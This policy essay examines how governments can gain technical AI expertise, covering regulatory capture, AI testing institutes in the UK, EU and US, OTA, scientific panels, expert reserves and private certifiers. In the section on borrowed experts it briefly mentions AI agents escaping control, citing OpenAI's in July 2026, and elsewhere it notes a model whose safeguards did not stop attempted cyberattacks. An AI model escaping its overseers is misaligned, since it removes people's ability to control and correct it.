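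More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. Uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules such as incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, because these produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures and compares seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. Only the EU required reports on how models were used and what effects they had after release. None let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'.

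They also explain why companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Companies that are required to keep records can't follow that advice.

The two sides therefore agree on much, including disclosure and outside testing. They differ more over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues take the burden of process rules a little too lightly. They point out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but a small company may not have the staff for it, and the documents can become a formality.

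If a regulator must prove that reviewers miss errors before it can act, a company can keep using its system while evidence is lacking. Requiring the company to prove that its reviewers catch errors, as Green proposed for government agencies, would keep the system out of use until that evidence exists. Governments could also reduce the scope for delay by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger which rule. For example, a law could require an employer to suspend a hiring system if its reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors planted to test them.

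### When companies steer the rules

The main objection to close collaboration is *regulatory capture*, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and wealth concentrated in a few firms. The first two are also the main reasons to collaborate, so a government that badly needs outside expertise is especially vulnerable to capture.

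*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about American AI policy with experts from government, universities and civil society. It counts industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often, with invented examples of how each could affect a rule on human oversight.

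| Channel | Interviews (out of 17) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies keep officials so busy with other risks that nobody discusses reviewers' workloads |
| Advocacy | 13 | A trade association asks legislators to remove a minimum review time |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies pay for research on explaining AI outputs, but not on whether reviewers catch errors |
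| Information management | 9 | A vendor publishes how often reviewers override its system, but not how many errors they miss |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous engineer on a question of employment law |
| Media capture | 7 | Journalists repeat a vendor's claim that a person checks every decision |

These counts reflect what experts worry about and don't measure how well each channel works. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have influenced the answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Most were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none than that large firms would seek strict rules to keep out competitors, which is the classic theory of capture. One gave the example of companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the EU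 AI Act so that the Act would cover fewer models.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, arguing that large AI companies' control over regulation and public debate is a significant threat to the rule of law.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the common theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, using 2,664 public comments that US agencies had received about AI. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine.

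Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but they measured citations rather than influence. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to write a well-referenced comment. Public comments may not change much anyway. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

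Companies have good reasons to take part. They know how their systems work, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators information and expertise. Companies also want stable rules, which help everyone who has to follow them. Companies often disagree with one another. For example, a firm that builds models may want its customers to carry the legal duties, while the customers want the firm to carry them.

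A company can also be right when its position on a rule would benefit it. Anthropic, for example, is probably right to oppose requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions. But Anthropic designed the test behind that argument, so it makes sense for someone else to repeat it.

Opponents of regulation also cite the danger of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes it among the reasons not to create a central government regulator for AI. But private bodies face similar pressure, especially if the companies they check pay them. Wei and colleagues count private regulators among the intermediaries through which industry can influence policy.

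### Questions that experts cannot settle

Even researchers with no ties to industry cannot decide how much harm is acceptable. For example, a benefits department's fraud model might flag 100 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent. If the department lowered the threshold, the model might flag 250, of which 60 are fraudulent. The change would catch 20 more frauds and delay payments to 130 more honest people, or 6.5 for each extra fraud. A statistician can calculate that ratio but has no special authority to say whether it is too high.

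Experts can also influence the decision by choosing what to report. A minister who hears only that the new threshold catches 50% more fraud will probably approve it. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction between an *issue advocate*, who presents evidence for one policy, and an *honest broker*, who sets out a wider range of options. An honest broker would also report the 130 delayed payments and explain what it would cost to have staff check flagged claims within a day.

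Experts disagree about goals, too. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 aims for regulating general-purpose AI, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm. Legislators have to be the ones who choose between such aims, because voters can remove them if they choose badly.

This objection limits what experts should decide, but it does not justify excluding them, because a minister who does not know about the 130 people cannot weigh their interests.

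### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Requiring experts to disclose their interests takes little effort, and there is some evidence that those interests matter. Tran and colleagues cite a study of American tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest and on work without peer review. In AI policy, Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Its website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Some of them have since listed such ties in other work. Disclosure helps readers judge advice, but it does not give regulators more independent experts to consult.

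Public funding could help researchers stay independent of technology companies. Brundage and Bryson recommended in 2016 that governments pay for research on AI's effects on society, because such funding is accountable to voters. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had received money from large technology companies or worked for them, so few of them were fully independent. The money may not have changed their findings, but the history of tobacco research is a good reason to worry that it did.

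More direct evidence supports limits on moving between government and industry. The economists Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But strict limits could make it harder for governments to recruit, since AI companies pay much more and few specialists will take a job that bars them from their own field afterwards. Barring former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a year or two would deter fewer candidates than a ban on working for AI companies.

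The evidence suggests that experts from different disciplines have to work on the same project to fix mismatches like the one between fairness measures and discrimination law. Brundage and Bryson report that the Human Genome Project paid for research on its ethical and legal implications, but that most observers thought this research had little effect on policy or the science. They recommend building such work into technical projects. For an oversight standard, a lawyer and a psychologist would help design the test of reviewers instead of commenting on it later.

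Affected people can contribute knowledge that experts lack, as campaigners did in Poland when they challenged the job-centre profiling. Inviting comments alone does not give them much influence. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 submissions from their analysis, including 8,327 from individuals, because they were too short to contain much substance. In a survey of 115 former officials at the US environmental regulator, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a benefit claimant can rarely supply alone. A seat on a committee would help more if it came with paid time, access to a statistician and a vote. Outside advisers to Ofqual, the exam regulator, had seats but could not change how it applied its grading algorithm.

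## How can technical expertise be built into government?

Governments can employ technical specialists, ask expert bodies for advice, borrow people from universities and companies, or license private organisations to check AI systems. These arrangements differ in cost, in how freely the experts can report bad news, and in whether anyone with power has to consider what they find.

| Arrangement | How it can affect a decision | Cost | Who can cut it off |
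|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, often before release, and briefs developers and ministers | £60 million a year | Ministers, or developers that refuse access |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission's leaders |
| CAISSI, in the US | Tests models under voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | The White House, the Commerce Department or developers |
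| US Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | Wrote studies that congressional committees requested | About $20 million a year | Congress |
| Scientific panels | Summarise research for governments; the EU's panel can also alert the regulator | Low, as most members have other jobs | The bodies that appoint them |
| Fellowships and reserves | Lend a specialist to an office for a limited time | Donors often pay for fellowships | The host office or the donor |
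| Licensed private bodies (proposed) | Certify developers that volunteer for oversight | Probably fees from developers | The licensing authority, or developers that leave |

### Testers in London and enforcers in Brussels

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the science department (DSIT), so ministers control its budget and leadership. But DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30, and this predictable funding lets it offer long-term jobs. According to the institute, it has more than 100 technical staff.

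The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Companies cooperate partly because skilled testers find faults in time to fix them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. This is some evidence that the British institute finds more, but companies choose what to publish, and the Americans may have reported faults privately.

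The British institute also has unusually good access to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Leung previously led a team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A government that wants people with recent experience of advanced models will almost have to hire from these companies, so outsiders need a way to check the institute's work, and publishing results helps them do that. In July 2026, UK AISI released cybersecurity results for two models whose parameters anyone can download, so other researchers can test the same models and dispute its findings.

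The EU has given its experts much more legal power than Britain has given its own. The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, can now demand a general-purpose model's parameters, which the British institute can only request. But the office is still hiring many of the people it needs to examine those parameters.

The AI Office is also less independent than some legislators wanted. The European Parliament asked in 2017 and again in 2019 for a separate European AI agency to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise (Stix, 2021, *Foundations for the Future*). The office belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to attract AI companies, so the same leaders may have to weigh fining a company against attracting its investment. This arrangement may be hard to undo, since Stix warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist.

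### How the United States sidelined its testers

The American institute changed a lot in two years, mostly because no law protected it. The Commerce Department set it up under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

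By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. If CAISI had spent $10 million a year for two years only on evaluations, the average cost would have been at most about $500,000. It published some of its results, including an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models (CAISI, 2026).

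All of this testing was voluntary, so a developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop taking part. The May announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Biden-era agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

By then the institute was already losing its leaders. In April, the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure and made Raman, the head of NIST, acting director.

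The institute's role also shrank. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the order requires the agencies only to consult NIST, although CAISI had been testing models' cyber abilities for some time.

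Soon afterwards, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. They also told it to remove the May announcement from its website, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally.

The halt was only partial. In July the American and British institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new Chinese model. In a letter, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October, CAISSI also helped write the voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents.

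In July, NIST was still advertising a job on the team that assesses advanced models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using a fast-track procedure for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". But CAISI's careers page, updated on 30 September, listed all six of its teams as not hiring, with no reason given. The teams may have filled their vacancies, but a shortage severe enough to justify special hiring rules in July is unlikely to have ended by September.

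In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as the British institute. Transformer had put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and the British figure at almost six times that. The difference is mostly due to accounting, since Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. At $1.33 to the pound, the first ratio matches a British budget of £60 million (about $80 million), and the second matches the £66 million (about $88 million) that Britain planned for 2025–26.

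Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

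The second view has some merit, because distance from the White House had not given the institute much influence. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little effect. The outcome depended on a struggle among the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the president's former AI adviser and several business leaders.

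The British institute is close to the Prime Minister and still publishes. If CAISSI reports privately to the White House and publishes nothing, officials can ignore or soften a finding without anyone outside government knowing. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the institute can warn people about a model's abilities without publishing instructions for using them.

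Members of both parties in Congress have objected. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, argues that publishing findings helps researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the institute's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million.

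### Pay, clearances and computers

CAISSI's $10 million would pay 50 people $200,000 each, roughly the ceiling on most federal salaries, and leave nothing for benefits or computers. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers considerably more and usually add shares. Governments can offer interesting work, access to secret information and a chance to serve the public, but many specialists would still have to take a large pay cut.

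More money for salaries would solve only part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged institute with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. If the technical staff were paid $200,000 each, their salaries would account for only a fifth to a quarter of the annual cost.

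Much of the rest would go on computers and protecting them. The proposal suggests 128 to 512 of the most advanced AI chips, at most about 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model. Some tests require a copy of a model's parameters, which foreign spies would want to steal, so the institute would need a facility that could withstand an attack by a foreign government. Without one, it could not safely keep companies' most powerful models and would have to test them on the companies' own computers.

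Hiring is slow even when there is money. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, reported in November 2025 that even the US government's expedited hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. A "secret" security clearance usually adds several months, and the highest clearances can take over a year. Many of these clearances are open only to American citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI specialists who work in the United States. Past drug use can also disqualify people or discourage them from applying.

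AI changes considerably while a specialist waits to be hired and cleared. Egan, Michaels and Withers report in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes, and that GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take more than two hours. On those figures, the length of the tasks doubled about every six months. At that rate, if a specialist waited six months for a job and another year for a clearance, the best models would be able to complete tasks about eight times as long by the end of the wait.

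Rules on conflicts of interest are another obstacle. Many AI researchers own shares or options in their employer and may have to sell them before they can advise the government. Few people will do that for a six-month job when their holdings could become far more valuable. The rules are still necessary, because someone whose savings depend on OpenAI's share price should not decide whether OpenAI's model is safe to release.

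Hiring experts won't give governments better access to companies' information. Egan and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to share information voluntarily as transparency becomes more expensive for them. They recommend that the White House and CAISI prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case that happens. The EU already has the power to require testing, so it would not have to pass a law during a dispute with a developer.

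### Advice for the people who write laws

Legislators need technical advice too. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly to avoid relying on the executive branch's experts. Committees requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which to approve. OTA's staff then worked with outside specialists and interested groups, often for a year or more. Their reports set out policy options and the likely effects of each without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 publications.

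Some reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, influenced legislation. In 1983, OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, but OTA gave members of both parties a neutral account of the evidence.

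In 1995, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Republicans had just won control of both houses and wanted to show they would cut Congress's own spending, though the saving, about $20 million a year, was tiny compared with the federal budget. Critics complained that OTA's studies often arrived too late to affect a vote and duplicated other agencies' work. OTA's doubts about President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile shield had also convinced some Republicans that it was biased.

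Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done some of OTA's former work. CAISSI could lose its funding in the same way. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's duties into law, which would make them harder for an administration to change, but it would not guarantee CAISSI any money.

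Britain's equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), has operated since 1989. It mainly produces briefings of a few pages, which outside experts check before publication. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many of them, and a board of MPs, peers and scientists oversees the office's work. POST is much smaller and cheaper than OTA was, which probably helped it survive.

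An MP could learn from a briefing by the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology that people often miss an AI system's mistakes. But a few pages are not enough to compare several methods of testing reviewers and estimate what each would cost a small employer. The former US Office of Technology Assessment could have spent a year on that question, but legislators might have voted before it finished.

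### Scientific panels

Scientific panels can draw on many more specialists than a government could employ, because members keep their existing jobs. More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel, but the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its writers have the final say on its contents. They published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in late 2025.

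Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. Approval makes it harder for them to disown the findings, but the process is slow, and a government can press for softer wording. Bengio's team can publish more quickly and bluntly, but no government has to accept or even respond to what they write.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American objections. No more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation. Under its founding resolution, the panel is to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", beginning with one for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The broad membership should make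 the findings more credible in countries without advanced AI companies, but the panel has no power over developers or regulators.

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct link to regulatory decisions. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for their expertise and their independence from AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then investigate the model, or subject it to stricter duties even if its developer used less computing power than the AI Act's threshold. It does not have to do either, but it would struggle to justify ignoring its own experts' warning if the model then caused an accident.

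Bengio's team and the UN panel mainly summarise existing research, so they cannot fill gaps in it. For example, there is little research on how often reviewers in real offices catch an AI system's errors. A minister will not find the answer in even an excellent summary of that research, so someone has to run the tests.

### Experts on loan

A small agency may need one person who understands AI, and need them soon. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. Horizon, another non-profit, places specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In June 2026 it announced a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The federal government also runs Tech Force, which has hired technologists for limited periods since 2025.

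These schemes can place a fellow in an office long before it could build its own technical team, which is useful because nobody can reliably predict which offices will need the expertise. In early 2026, the US Treasury had little to do with AI policy. By June it was helping to lead the classified test of AI models and setting up a centre to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. CISA received several other new tasks, although it had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

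Fellows can have a lot of influence because they are there when officials draft a bill or prepare questions for a hearing, but their effect is hard to identify. Host offices often pay them little or nothing, so others fund them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that gives heavily to work on AI risk, paid for much of Horizon's early work. In 2023, critics complained that this funding directed Congress's attention towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Funding from several unrelated donors, or from Congress itself, would reduce that concern.

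Fellowships are too slow for an emergency, so LawAI proposed a national reserve of AI experts whom the government would vet, clear and train in advance. Reservists would keep their normal jobs, take part in regular exercises and join the government briefly in a crisis, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries, and that people who work on the latest models know more about them.

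Training reservists could cost much less than employing specialists full-time. Employing 200 specialists at $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year in salaries. Paying 200 reservists at the same rate for two weeks of training would cost about $1.5 million, plus the cost of security clearances and running the exercises.

The government already has ways to bring in outside experts temporarily, but each has drawbacks. One arrangement lets it share the cost of a secondment with a university or non-profit, but excludes AI companies. It can appoint people from companies as temporary consultants, but they may not do work that regular government employees already do. A third type of appointment allows a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the person's employer.

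Conflicts of interest would be hardest to avoid in a crisis. If another company's agents escaped as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the people who understood them best would mostly be that company's employees, and many of the other qualified people would work for its competitors. A company in an emergency would also be reluctant to lend its best staff. The government would need to recruit enough reservists from universities and non-profits to investigate a company without relying on its employees or its competitors.

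In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the government's personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside experts much like the one LawAI had proposed. The government would call on such a reserve only after an incident, so these experts could help investigators but would not replace permanent staff who test models before release.

### Private inspectors under licence

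Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a way for governments to manage with fewer experts of their own. His 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards for AI developers and check that the developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from *tort* claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

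For example, if a criminal used a certified company's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could not win compensation from the company. But the protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, so a rejected job applicant could still sue over discrimination.

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Companies change their models almost weekly, so he proposes that the private bodies examine the whole company, including its internal models and safety procedures, rather than a single version of a model. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and governments could learn which approach works best. His plan includes safeguards to keep competition from lowering standards.

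Even so, developers would choose their own inspectors, which gives the inspectors a reason to be lenient. If a lenient inspector certified a dangerous company, victims would be worse off than without the scheme, because they would have lost a legal claim without gaining any protection.

A government that relied on certifiers to examine AI developers would still need its own experts. Staff who could not evaluate a model themselves would struggle to tell a rigorous certifier from a lax one until an accident occurred. The government might need fewer specialists than if it examined every developer itself, but they would have to be good enough to find what a certifier had missed.

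The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISSI a similar role. Companies that develop the most advanced models would need an auditor licensed and overseen by CAISSI, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISSI would have to expand first, since it could hardly supervise a new industry of auditors on its present budget.

### When does a finding change a decision?

Experts have the most influence when their evidence could change a decision that someone is about to make. OTA reported on lie detectors while members of Congress were considering whether to restrict them. When the British institute finds a weakness in an unreleased model, the developer can still fix it easily. CAISI also tested Anthropic's model in time to inform a decision, but the officials making it did not have to consider the results.

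A government could require a minister who rejects an official evaluation of an AI model to give written reasons, in public or, if the findings are classified, to a committee of legislators. The minister would still make the decision, and could conclude that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. But an evaluator's warning would be much harder to suppress, and voters or legislators could judge the minister's reasons.

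Technical expertise is easier to build into public purchasing, because an agency has to decide whether to buy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI systems during procurement. If an agency could not sign a contract until a system had passed the evaluators' tests, the evaluators would have influence even without power over developers.

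Very little of this expertise is focused on the people who oversee AI. The British institute, the AI Office's safety staff and CAISSI concentrate on the most advanced models, and the American proposals for more experts are mainly about national security. CAISSI's Applied Systems team comes closest, because it studies how people use AI in real work. The national authorities that will enforce the EU's oversight rules for hiring and credit systems need people who can plant errors, measure how many of them reviewers catch, and work out why reviewers miss the rest.

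A labour inspectorate that wants to test reviewers needs statisticians, psychologists and lawyers, who are easier to find. It doesn't need a secure computing centre or staff with top-secret clearances. Ten specialists on £80,000 each would cost £800,000 a year in salaries, a little over 1% of the British institute's budget, and DWP could start with fewer.
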